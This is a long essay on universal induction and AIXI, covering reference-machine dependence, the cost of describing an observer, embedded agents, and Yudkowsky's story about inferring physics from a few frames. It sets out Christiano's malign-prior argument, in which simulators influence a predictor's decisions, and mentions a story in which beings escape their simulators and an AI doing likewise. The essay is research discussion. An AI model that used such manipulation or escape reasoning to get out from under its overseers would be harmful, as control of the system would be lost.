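Two rules rarely have exactly equal weight. Ties seem common in the formula with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ because K counts whole bits, which has the effect of rounding. When the prior counts every program, a rule's weight is a sum over all the programs that carry it out, including the shortest one, versions of it with idle instructions, and versions that first imitate some other computer. Two such infinite sums will hardly ever be equal unless the machine treats the two rules symmetrically. For example, a machine might pair each program with another of the same length that prints the opposite bits, which would make 0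 and 1 exactly equally probable before any data arrived. Between noisy rules, even an exact tie disappears as soon as one of them gives the data a slightly higher probability.

For most purposes, a near-tie between two rules is as bad as an exact tie. A lead of two bits means odds of 4 to 1, which is enough to decide a bet but not to establish which rule describes the real world. Measuring the same two rules on a different reference machine can also erase the lead.

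### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Any universal machine can imitate any other, and this limits how far two of them can disagree. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states the limit, which is known as the invariance theorem, like this:

$$K_U(s)\le K_U(V)+K_V(s)$$

Here $K_U(V)$ is the length of the shortest interpreter, a string that makes machine U behave like machine V from then on. U can print any string s by loading this interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on s, and then running V's shortest program for s. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, using a different interpreter. So the complexities of s on U and V differ by at most a constant c, and the corresponding weights differ by a factor of at most $2^c$.

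The choice of machine matters when the record is short. Suppose that on a plain machine A, "zeros for ever" takes 5 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 14. A second machine, B, starts by reading one bit of its program. If the bit is 0, B prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. If the bit is 1, B passes the rest of the program to A. B is universal because it can do anything A can do with a program one bit longer.

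| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of "zeros for ever" | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| Length of "ten zeros, then ones" | 14 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds between them after ten zeros | 512 to 1 for zeros | 32 to 1 for ones |
| Chance that the next bit is a one | 0.2 per cent | 97 per cent |

The last row leaves out all other rules. Each rule is at most 1 bit longer and at most 13 bits shorter on B than on A, so the invariance theorem holds with small constants. Yet two agents with the same ten observations make opposite predictions with great confidence.

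Goodman made the same point about ordinary words. If a language has "green" and "blue" as basic words, then the definition of "grue" has to mention when somebody observed the emerald. But a language could instead start with "grue" and a matching word for the reverse, and then the definition of "green" would have to mention time. Neth calls machines like B "gruesome" and points out that the theory doesn't exclude them.

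One hypothesis stays ahead of another on a new machine if its lead is larger than the two constants combined. Moving from A to B can add at most 1 bit to "zeros for ever" and remove at most 13 from its rival, so only a lead of more than 14 bits would be certain to survive. The actual lead was 9 bits, and it became a deficit of 5.

Evidence can give one hypothesis a lead large enough to outweigh the choice of machine. A rule that predicts a 20-bit record perfectly gains only 20 bits over a hypothesis that treats each bit as a fair coin flip, which isn't much if the constants for translating between machines are 50 bits each. A photograph might separate two rules about pixels by hundreds of thousands of bits, and then no reasonable change of machine would affect their ranking. But when two hypotheses are in a temporary tie, having predicted the record equally well so far, their ranking comes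 entirely from the prior, and the choice of machine can affect it as much after a million frames as after one.

On A and B the disagreement ends with the eleventh bit, which eliminates one of the two rules whether it is a zero or a one. A machine built around a later change would make the disagreement last longer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, the difference between them becomes negligible per bit, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies when we ask what follows from three particular photographs.

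Müller's own example is more extreme than machine B. In it, s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural-looking machine, the probability of s is about $2^{-1,000,000}$. But we can change the machine so that it prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on the original machine when the first bit is 1. The probability of s is then at least a half.

A universal machine can be built to give any two computable hypotheses about equal weight. It runs one hypothesis when its program starts with 00, runs the other when it starts with 01, and otherwise behaves normally. Each hypothesis then has about a quarter of the total weight, even if one is "zeros for ever" and the other is a detailed simulation of a particular chess club. The builder can also favour one hypothesis as strongly as they like by giving it a sufficiently shorter code than the other.

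The freedom also extends beyond pairs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Leike and Hutter's lemma that any mixture of a universal prior with another prior that a computer can approximate from below is itself universal. A prior that takes 99 per cent of its weight from one favoured theory and 1 per cent from an ordinary universal mixture is therefore universal. Leike proves that a badly chosen prior can also make AIXI "misbehave drastically". However, no choice of machine can give a computable hypothesis a weight of zero, so contrary evidence can always overturn the ranking eventually.

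### The search for a natural machine

Almost everyone would agree that machine A is more natural than machine B, but defining "natural" has proved very hard.

Müller's attempt starts from the observation that contrived machines are hard to imitate. In the example with a million coin tosses, the contrived machine turns into the natural one after reading a single 1, but the natural machine needs all million bits of s to imitate the contrived one. Suppose a universal machine receives random bits one at a time and, after each bit, counts as whichever machine it now behaves like, with any bit skipped that would leave it no longer universal. This produces a random walk from machine to machine, and one might expect the walk to spend much more time at natural machines than at contrived ones. The share of time at each machine could then be its weight, and averaging over all machines with those weights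 would give a prior that doesn't depend on any one of them.

It doesn't work, because the walk never settles into stable shares of time at each machine. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The i-th machine turns into the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$ after i random bits. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least about a 29 per cent chance of following it for ever, and the long-run share of time at every machine is zero.

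Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, every machine resets to a chosen machine when a chosen word appears in its input. But somebody has to choose the word and the machine, so the shares still depend on an arbitrary choice.

Müller's second argument is more general. If the outputs of any collection of machines are relabelled by a fixed computable rule, such as swapping 0 and 1, the new machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A criterion based only on which machines can imitate which therefore can't favour either collection. He connects this to physics. To measure the complexity of a gas, someone must first write its state as a string of bits, and could list either the positions or the velocities first. Each order is a renaming of the same states, and the complexity depends on which order they choose. Müller concludes that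 every attempt to remove the constants must fail.

That conclusion goes further than his theorems, which cover only the approach through imitation. It is still hard to see a way round it. Anyone who replied that some labellings are more natural than others would need a standard of naturalness for labellings, and that is the original problem again. The argument does leave room for an approximate answer, since a simple relabelling changes complexities by only a few bits. Sensible ways of writing down a gas might agree closely with one another even if none of them is uniquely correct. (The freedom to rename also affects people who decode files, who may recover the structure and not the meaning.)

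Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture predicts well, and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. He and others have proved that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a computable set of weights for the mixture. The same family of priors also results if the program bits come from certain other computable sources instead of fair coin flips, and then a short program no longer has a high probability just because it is short. The guarantee of good predictions in the long run comes from dominance, which means that the mixture gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each rule in it gives.

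Machines A and B illustrate his point. One way to measure a prediction's loss is to take minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a prediction of one half has a loss of 1 bit. A mixture's total loss exceeds the true rule's by at most $-\log_2 w$, where w is the true rule's starting weight. If the zeros go on for ever, this limit is 5 bits on machine A and 6 bits on machine B. An agent using B incurs about five of its 6 bits at the eleventh step, when it expects a one, and then predicts as well as the agent using A, so the difference between them is trivial over a long life.

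Sterkenburg's criticism seems right about the guarantee, and it is most damaging when data are scarce. If the record ends after ten zeros, the only prediction needed is for the eleventh digit, and that prediction depends entirely on the weights.

Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must favour simplicity in one sense. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a thousandth of the weight, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. Only finitely many descriptions have any given length, so very long ones must get very little weight. But a prior could still prefer longer descriptions to shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits, so this requirement doesn't determine whether a 5-bit rule gets more weight than a 14-bit one.

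### Convergence, convention and what every machine shares

Defenders of the universal prior usually answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth finds this reply in Rathmanner and Hutter, among others, and explains why it is true. Each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. So no two universal priors disagree about which events are impossible, and a classic theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then applies. With probability one, by the priors' own lights, the largest disagreement between them shrinks to zero. (There are exceptional sequences on which it doesn't.)

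Neth accepts the result but points out that it doesn't help in the short run. Defenders usually answer the objection that the universal prior is incomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't combine this answer with the result, because the approximations don't have to converge with one another.

His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method of prediction, Putnam builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of no more than a half. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns to predict it. If the method treats every bit as a fair coin flip, for example, the sequence can be all zeros. The method will always give the next zero a probability of a half, while another computable method may be certain of zeros from the start. Two approximations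 to the universal prior can fail to learn different sequences in this way, and may therefore disagree permanently. Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about what is possible would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

A defender could reply that the approximations are only tools for working out what the true, incomputable prior implies. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior. AIXI has one by definition, so this objection doesn't apply to it and the convergence reply holds, though that reply doesn't cover small amounts of data. The problem is worse for a real system, because its starting assumptions might still matter after a very long record.

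*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also offers a basis for a more modest defence. Rathmanner and Hutter compare induction with deduction and treat the prior as the counterpart of the non-logical axioms, the premises about a subject that logic itself doesn't supply. We don't consider it a flaw in logic that its conclusions depend on premises. On this view, the choice of machine is an assumption that the user should state. Many Bayesians would accept that, since they regard every prior as an expression of someone's opinions. But accepting it means giving up the hope that an agent with almost no data could have one correct set of beliefs.

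Another option is to count as predictions only the claims that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach and notes that theorists in the field already do so by proving only theorems that don't depend on the machine. The result for n zeros meets this standard. On every universal machine, the chance of a one after n zeros is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, so it goes to zero as n grows. The claim that an eleventh zero will follow the first ten doesn't meet it, because machine B gives that claim a probability of 3 per cent. The standard is consistent, but very few statements about a short record would meet it.

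*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people should agree on one machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language and use an interpreter to translate them, and the theory would account separately for what each person already knows. If several machines had an equal claim, the agreed machine could store interpreters for all of them and select one with a short pointer, which would need only two bits for three machines. The constants that cause problems for the theory would then be small and the same for everybody.

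Agreement of this kind makes calculations comparable and excludes machines built to win an argument. It may not make the beliefs more accurate, because a convention can't guarantee that the world is simple on the agreed machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers a partial result on which machines could be suitable. If a class of universal machines has properties that are good for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights. Any natural class would have to meet this condition, but many classes might meet it.

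The machines that people would probably agree on also contain information about this universe, because programmers developed their languages here and physicists developed notation for writing known laws compactly. If someone picks a machine because it makes the known laws of physics 100 bits shorter, those laws start with about $2^{100}$ times as much weight as before. An agent with that machine starts with the equivalent of 100 bits of evidence for those laws, before its record contains any data.

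## What it costs to place an observer in a world

An agent that knew the correct laws of physics couldn't predict its next input from them alone. Newton's laws describe how a planet moves given its position and speed, but they also fit a universe with no planets. To produce a string of bits, a hypothesis must also specify a starting state, the outcomes of any random events, a place and time to observe from, and a rule that turns what happens there into input.

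The location cost is the number of bits needed to specify where and when the observer is. The read-out rule, which some writers call a bridge rule, is the part of the hypothesis that turns physical events into input bits. The universal prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit needed to specify the observer's location, the read-out rule or the physical laws.

### Why the observer belongs in the score

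Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the case with a deliberately absurd theory. It consists of an endless string made by joining all the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), which gives 11011100101… A program of a few lines can print it. The string contains every finite pattern of bits, so if a finite digital recording could capture the whole history of our universe, the string contains that recording. If completeness and length were the only criteria, this would be a better theory of everything than physics.

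Nobody could use it to predict anything, though, without knowing where our universe is in the string. Because the string lists the numbers in order, the address of a recording is the recording itself, read as a number. The address therefore contains all the information missing from the short program.

Hutter therefore splits a hypothesis into two programs. The program q generates a universe, written as a string $u^q$, and the program s reads that string and prints what one observer in it would see:

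$$U(s,u^q)=o$$

Hutter's observer is an ordinary video camera, which avoids arguments about human minds. The program s must specify the camera's location, its orientation and how it turns light into bits. Hutter selects the pair (q, s) with the smallest total length, ℓ(q) + ℓ(s), among those whose output matches the observer's record.

The same rule applies to a multiverse that runs every possible program. A short program can generate it, but finding our universe in it requires specifying our universe's program, which is an ordinary physical theory. The full description is therefore longer than that theory alone by a constant.

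Hutter also applies the rule to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The tables record the sky as seen from the Earth, so a model with the Earth at the centre needs only a simple read-out rule. A model with the Sun at the centre has simpler motions but needs a change of coordinates. If the two were equally accurate, the Sun-centred model would be better only if its motions saved more bits than the change of coordinates added. It was also more accurate, which counts further in its favour. The example is worrying for an agent with little data because a bit counts the same wherever it appears in a hypothesis. AIXI could therefore prefer a false law that is longer than the true one if its read-out rule is much shorter.

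If the laws involve chance, as those of quantum theory seem to, Hutter adds $|\log_2 P(o)|$ bits, where $P(o)$ is the probability that the theory and the observer program together give to the record. That probability is a sum over all the histories in which the observer would have seen the same thing, so the hypothesis doesn't need to specify whether a particular atom in a distant galaxy decayed. It does need to account for the presence of a camera at the chosen spot. In a universe that develops by chance, a fixed set of coordinates would point to empty space in nearly every history. A rule that searches for a camera would succeed more often, but the program would then have to define what a camera is.

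### The length of an address

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to locate an observer. About $10^{22}$ stars exist now, and perhaps three times as many have existed in all. If a program lists them in order of formation, the Sun's position in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a plain program for known physics would fill ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. Adding the 111 bits would lengthen that shortest program by less than one per cent.

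This leaves out the code for recognising stars, planets and people, which a program that deals in elementary particles would have to include. Specifying a location by coordinates avoids the need for that code. A reader commenting on *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets*, a forum post about learning the world from very little data, estimates that describing the whole universe would take kilobits. The reader thinks fewer than 50 bits would locate the Earth in space and fewer than 20 more would pick out a year.

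Those figures are too low. A sphere with a radius of 45 billion light-years has a volume of about $3.8\times10^{32}$ cubic light-years, so picking out one cubic light-year takes 108 bits. The 48 bits in the reader's sketch would only narrow the position to a region about a million light-years across, which has room for many galaxies and is far too large to locate a camera.

| What the address picks out | Bits |
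|---|---:|
| One cubic light-year of the observable universe | 108 |
| One year in 4.5 billion | 32 |
| One cubic metre of the observable universe | 267 |
| One second in 4.5 billion years | 57 |

Specifying an observer's location to within a cubic metre and a second takes about 325 bits, and specifying the camera's direction to within a degree adds about 24. The correction doesn't change the reader's conclusion, because 325 bits is still very little compared with the 16,000 bits that describe physics or the seven million bits in a photograph.

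The penalty for specifying an address can also be smaller than this when the record is short, because the agent can combine the weights of all the addresses that fit. Suppose 16 of the 36 tiles in a small grid world have no wall beside them. Naming a tile takes 5.2 bits, so each hypothesis of the form "I am on this tile" starts with a 5.2-bit penalty. After a reading of 0000, 16 of those hypotheses survive, and their combined weight is only 1.2 bits below that of the full set. Similarly, if a 20-bit record fits one place in a million, the combined weight of all the addresses in a universe falls by about 20 bits. The full 325-bit penalty applies only once the record rules out every other place. With 20 bits of data, a physical world's weight remains negligible because of the length of its laws and read-out rule.

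### Why the read-out rule is harder to price

Light enters a camera and builds up charge in a sensor, a circuit converts the charge to numbers, and the numbers travel down a wire. If the simulated world already contains all this equipment, the read-out rule might only have to check a particular wire a million times a second and write 1 whenever the voltage is high. The lens and the sensor need no extra description, because the laws and starting conditions (with some luck in the random events) have already produced them.

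But the Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so the wire leaves its cubic metre in a small fraction of a millisecond. To follow the wire, the rule needs a definition of "wire" in terms of particles or fields, and a way to pick out the right one in a machine that may contain billions. Alternatively, the rule could include a model of a camera and apply it to the light at some point in space. This would avoid the search for a wire but require a description of the camera's optics and electronics.

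Hutter gives no figure for any of this. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) considers an agent that predicts what a person will type next, and thinks that picking out the typing from a simulated universe is likely to be "a very complicated procedure". In other worlds, the program that reads the data can be very short. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and Xu allows about two bytes for an instruction to read one of its cells at regular intervals. The program's length therefore depends on whether the data appear in a form that a short program can find. For a camera on Earth, the program might take a few thousand bits or a few million, and there seems to be no good way to narrow that down without writing it.

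### A universe with a camera, or only the pictures

Any hypothesis that includes a universe has to compete with programs that generate the same pictures without one. Suppose the laws take 16,000 bits, the observer's address 325 and the read-out rule 50,000 (an invented number), while a program that models only how neighbouring pixels tend to match takes 2,000. The universe hypothesis is then about 64,000 bits longer, and it makes up the difference only if it can encode the pictures in that many fewer bits.

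| Bits the universe saves on each new picture | Pictures needed to catch up |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 644 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

A program that models physics could save bits by using physical relationships that pixel statistics don't capture. For example, all the shadows in a scene fall away from the same light, and a chair seen from behind is the same chair. If a picture takes a million bits to describe, a saving of 10,000 is one per cent, which seems possible for varied scenes. When a fixed camera faces a wall, there is almost nothing to save after the first frame, so the drawing program could remain shorter than the physics program indefinitely.

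The drawing program can also improve. Several thousand more bits might add solid objects, a light source and falling motion, which would achieve most of the compression without any galaxies or atoms. Such a program is already a small world, so "a universe" and "just the pictures" are two ends of a scale. Xu points out that simulating the entire universe could take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, because the universe probably began in a much simpler state. That advantage shrinks if the laws involve chance, because the Big Bang then doesn't determine where somebody left the chair, and both the universe and the small world need extra bits to specify it. The universe does provide good probabilities for what a room contains, since rooms with chairs are much more common in its histories than rooms with random heaps of matter.

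For chess, the statistical program has an even better chance. A thousand games of 80 moves contain 80,000 moves. If simulating real players saved a tenth of a bit per move, it would save 8,000 bits over those games, and a simulated universe that started 64,000 bits behind would need about 8,000 games to catch up. A better statistical model of human players might achieve most of that saving without simulating them.

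If a computer really did generate the pictures, as with an artificial image of an apple, the drawing program should remain a better explanation than a whole universe, however many pictures arrive. A universe that explains them must contain that computer and the same drawing program, so including the universe doesn't shorten the description of the images themselves.

Hutter cautiously suggests that a non-trivial q in the shortest pair of programs might count as evidence for an objective reality. But his own result about the multiverse shows that we can always move the physics from q into s, by letting q generate every universe and s find ours, while adding only a constant to the total length. Such a small difference in length is weak evidence about what exists. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller instead takes the observer's data as basic and assumes that universal induction governs what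 comes next. He argues that observers will then typically see what they would see if they lived in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. On that view, the world is an approximate description of the data, and we don't need a second account of what produces the data.

### Nelson's "Deductable World"

In his October 2007 blog post *AIXI, draft 0.21*, Rolf Nelson described conditions under which a model of a whole world, with the agent's body in it, would beat every other explanation. He imagined a world that runs on a few simple laws and a supply of random numbers. Intelligent beings evolve there and build a cut-down AIXI with limits on the length and running time of its programs. They expose its input to random parts of their world and let it observe the local effects of its outputs.

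Nelson calls the world "Deductable" if, within some number C of cycles, the agent gives nearly all its weight to one program of a certain form, or to a few. A program of this form

- simulates the world with laws simple enough for the agent to compute,
- contains instructions for finding the agent's input and output channels in that world, and
- skips the inside of the agent's hardware, using the agent's real outputs in place of a simulation of them.

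This defines a type of world without proving that any world belongs to it. Nelson admits that many of his assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, the agent's hardware can't be destroyed, and its limits and horizon are fixed but can be as large as the argument requires. He also gives no value for C, so we can't tell from the draft how much data would be enough.

He thinks our world is similar apart from the indestructible hardware, because people have worked out that they live in a larger world with regular laws. That is some evidence, but he notes that people had help from innate cognitive rules that natural selection had shaped over a very long time. An agent with a blank prior would need more data to make up for lacking those rules. An agent that receives a thousand chess games and can't act also fails both conditions on the input, because the games cover one narrow activity and it has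 no actions whose effects it could observe.

### Inputs that somebody produced on purpose

Nelson wanted an agent that models its world in this way because he thought it might be possible to make it doubt which world it was in. In his example, Alice can build a safe AI, while Bob would try to and build AIXI by mistake. A coin toss decides which of them goes ahead. Alice announces beforehand that if she wins, her AI will run a copy of AIXI and give it the inputs it would have received if Bob had won. An AIXI that receives those inputs can't tell whether it is Bob's machine or the copy in Alice's simulation. Its odds depend only on the lengths L of the two programs:

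$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{Alice won})}{P(\text{Bob won})}=L(\text{Bob won})-L(\text{Alice won})$$

Both programs simulate the same history up to the toss, and the toss itself costs the same either way. They differ mainly in how they find the agent. One might look for the first powerful AI in the world's history, and the other for the second. If "second" took three more bits than "first", the odds would be 8 to 1 that Bob won, and no input could change them until the simulation departed from what Bob's machine would have seen. (Even a small chance of being in the simulation may affect what AIXI does.)

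Paul Christiano made a more far-reaching argument in a blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", and Xu's essay sets it out in detail. Some programs compute simple universes in which intelligent life evolves. Some of the inhabitants may realise that agents in other universes predict with the universal prior, and that the prior includes the program for their own universe. They could then find a place in their universe that a short read-out rule would select, write accurate predictions of another universe there, and change those predictions when an important decision depends on them. People with their own aims would then influence the predictions of an agent using the prior, which is why Xu calls the prior "malign".

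The argument relies on the read-out rule. A direct hypothesis about a person on Earth has to include instructions for finding that person's typing. A universe with helpful inhabitants needs only a simple instruction, such as "read this cell every so many steps", because the inhabitants do the complicated work of finding the person and putting the answer in the cell. Their work takes an enormous amount of computation, but the universal prior depends only on program length.

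Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it takes to describe such a universe. Programmers who compete to write short code have written its rules in about 6 bytes, a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes 8, and the read-out instruction takes about 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody knows whether any 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life, so the true figure could be far higher.

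The inhabitants can also benefit by ignoring most of the observers they might predict. Xu guesses that they would care about one universe in a million to a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those would gain them 30 to 40 bits. That doesn't cover even the 128 bits, so the rest would have to come from the address and the read-out rule in the direct hypothesis. The address can supply a few hundred bits at most. The inhabitants' universe also loses weight for every record they might have sent instead of ours. Whether they have an overall advantage depends mostly on the length of the read-out rule, which nobody knows.

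Xu also points out that an agent making an important decision would have at least a megabyte of information in its record, which makes the 16 bytes for a universe look very small. But the inhabitants have to match the same megabyte, so the record's size alone doesn't favour them. Still, the argument concerns agents with long records, because after 20 bits the agent gives most of its weight to short programs that contain no inhabitants.

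### Replies to the malign-prior argument

Xu argues that the simulators' program can predict correctly and then deviate without the deviation adding to its length, because the program contains no instruction to deviate. Its laws produce people, and the people decide when to deviate. A rule like "zeros for a million steps, then ones" does have to be longer than one that never deviates, because it has to state the number.

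Another objection is that civilisations with opposite aims would cancel one another out. Xu thinks the simplest universe would probably dominate, since each extra bit needed to describe a universe halves its influence. A third objection is that the easiest places to point to are near the beginning of a universe, before anybody has evolved to control them. But a direct hypothesis about a person on Earth also has to point to a late time, and some very large numbers have short descriptions, so timing doesn't clearly put the simulators at a disadvantage.

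Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to reject the argument. If the universal prior really supports the hypothesis that an agent is in a simulation, he thought, then the agent should take the possibility seriously, and there is no attack to worry about. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he quotes an accounting by Wei Dai that helped to make the problem clearer. Suppose our universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws L, with different starting conditions I and different addresses A. The descriptions of the original and of a simulated copy then have the lengths

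$$K(L)+K(I_{\text{ours}}\mid L)+K(A_{\text{ours}}\mid\ldots)$$

$$K(L)+K(I_{\text{theirs}}\mid L)+K(A_{\text{copy}}\mid\ldots)$$

where the dots stand for everything already described. The simulators and their equipment don't appear as separate terms, because they develop from the starting conditions. If the lengths are about equal, each copy has about as much weight as the original. A trillion copies would have a trillion times as much, which is worth 40 bits. (This assumes that a copy's address is no longer than the original's. With coordinates that is plausible, since any cubic metre in a universe of a given size takes about the same number of bits.)

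Wyeth had objected that the simulators' program must also specify our planet. He now thinks that much of this takes no extra bits. Nothing in Solomonoff induction specifies that it runs on a computer, so its inputs might as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine, whereas simulators who want to influence decisions would only bother with decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God exists because it would otherwise be surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock.

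Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early, have a lot of computing power to spare, and contain people who care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Each time an obvious moment for interference passes without any, the copies in which it would have happened drop out. Solomonoff's error bound also limits the total damage. But the copies may drop out slowly, and one wrong prediction at an important moment could do a lot of harm. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", which seems reasonable given how many conditions have to hold together.

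Limiting running time is a possible remedy, since a program that must first evolve a civilisation is very slow. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one reader proposes using only programs below a fixed length and running time, and expects this to behave sensibly. Another replies that the time limit would also exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because they need so much computation. The remaining programs would predict efficiently without describing the world, and it would be hard to know what they do outside the data they were fitted to.

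People also disagree about whether the universal prior is to blame. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) maintains that the malignity argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. A review posted under Xu's essay reaches a similar view by different reasoning, arguing that any agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own inputs, and can reason well enough about which universes might contain simulators. In the reviewer's example, wizards summon a being to save their world. The being easily works out the world's laws but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Simulators who take an interest in summoned beings would explain that, so the being concludes that they exist and tries to please them.

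### AIXI outside its own world

Nelson's model leaves out the inside of the agent's hardware, and AIXI has to leave a similar gap in every world it considers. Its hypotheses can include the camera, the robot and every transistor in the robot's computer, but not the fact that this computer is choosing AIXI's actions. A maximisation in the formula determines each future action, whatever the environment program contains.

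Rob Bensinger discusses the consequences in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and an invented defender of the theory. His standard example is an agent that might drop an anvil on its head. The defender suggests attaching a scanner that reads the agent's transistors, so the agent can learn how its hardware behaves. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still calculate its future actions as though nothing could damage the process that selects them. People learn about a drug by watching what it does to others because they think of themselves as similar to those others, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is one of the minds it observes.

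The defender also suggests small punishments whenever the agent approaches something dangerous. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI what its trainers will punish, and it may correctly predict that they will miss an unfamiliar danger. Both have a point, because training could make such an agent behave sensibly around known hazards without correcting its picture of the world.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who sees the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running their mind. They then test the most obvious repair, applying the universal prior to actions and inputs together as one sequence. The resulting agent, "joint AIXI", tries to explain its own actions by the same rules as everything else.

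Joint AIXI can fail even in an easy environment that just returns each action bit as the next input. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that its predictor gives to the correct inputs shrinks towards zero. Standard AIXI doesn't have this problem, because "return the action" is one of its hypotheses and keeps a fixed share of the prior. For deterministic environments, the failure disappears if joint AIXI's predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. The bad sequence of actions is also incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter choose it adversarially. In use, the agent would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose that sequence.

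A more developed repair uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about what other programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle. They may answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. If the hypotheses can consult such an oracle, they can describe an AIXI-like agent. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation. They are less convinced by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's theory, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. The theory seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

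*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include them, and they predict their own actions along with their inputs, so an agent's actions become evidence about everything else. If two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, while an agent outside its world has no reason to make that connection.

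For an agent with almost no data, its own existence could be its most informative evidence. An embedded agent that had received only 20 bits could still reason that something must be running it, so universes with computers are more likely than universes containing only dust. This would also shorten the description of where its inputs come from, and so reduce the advantage that simulators gain because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer exists. AIXI can't use any of this evidence, because none of its hypotheses includes anything that is running it.

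## Could three frames of a falling apple reveal the laws of gravity?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be directly considering the theory, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends. We can work out how much of this holds for an ideal agent by using rough description lengths for laws, addresses and read-out rules.

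### The story behind the claim

The story is set on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 by today's scale. Stars across the sky begin to change brightness, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People treat each brightening or dimming as a bit. The bits fall into groups of 32, and after about four and a half hours, at bit 16,385, the message starts to approximately repeat. That suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The stars stop changing after seven weeks, when the grid has 256 rows, so the whole picture is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

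After years of analysis, two theories remain. According to one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, in which three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. According to the other, it is a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. To catch theories that only fit the data in hindsight, researchers give brilliant students the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the remaining 224. The students arrive at the same two theories and can't improve on them.

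The second grid arrives ten years later and rules out the leading automata, because it doesn't match the next step of any of them. It does fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. Physicists write equations for these movements, but the equations leave too much open to describe a whole universe, and physicists have to revise them when the third grid shows acceleration. The people eventually work out that slow and not very bright aliens are simulating their universe, and they trick their way out of it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might do the same to us.

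The third grid corresponds to the third frame of the apple. But the story supports the claim less than it seems to. A planet of geniuses studied four million bits for ten years and couldn't tell the better theory from a false one, until 128 bits of a new kind let them do so at once. Some readers also objected that the people in the story could compare the grids with their own world, which had its own physics and mathematics. Yudkowsky, who had anticipated this objection, thinks mathematicians would have invented vector spaces, projections and calculus even if they had never seen a ball accelerate, just as Bernhard Riemann worked out curved geometry before Einstein had a use for it. That seems plausible, but it only explains how a theory becomes a candidate. AIXI starts with every computable theory as a candidate, so the claim depends on how much weight it could give the right one after seeing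 three frames.

### What "under consideration" could mean

Yudkowsky's phrase could mean any of these:

1. General relativity has some weight. For AIXI this is true before any data arrive, because every computable environment has a positive weight, including those that follow Einstein's equations as closely as anyone likes. If such an environment took 16,000 bits to describe, which was Hutter's guess for known physics, its starting weight would be about $2^{-16{,}000}$. The apple has nothing to do with it.
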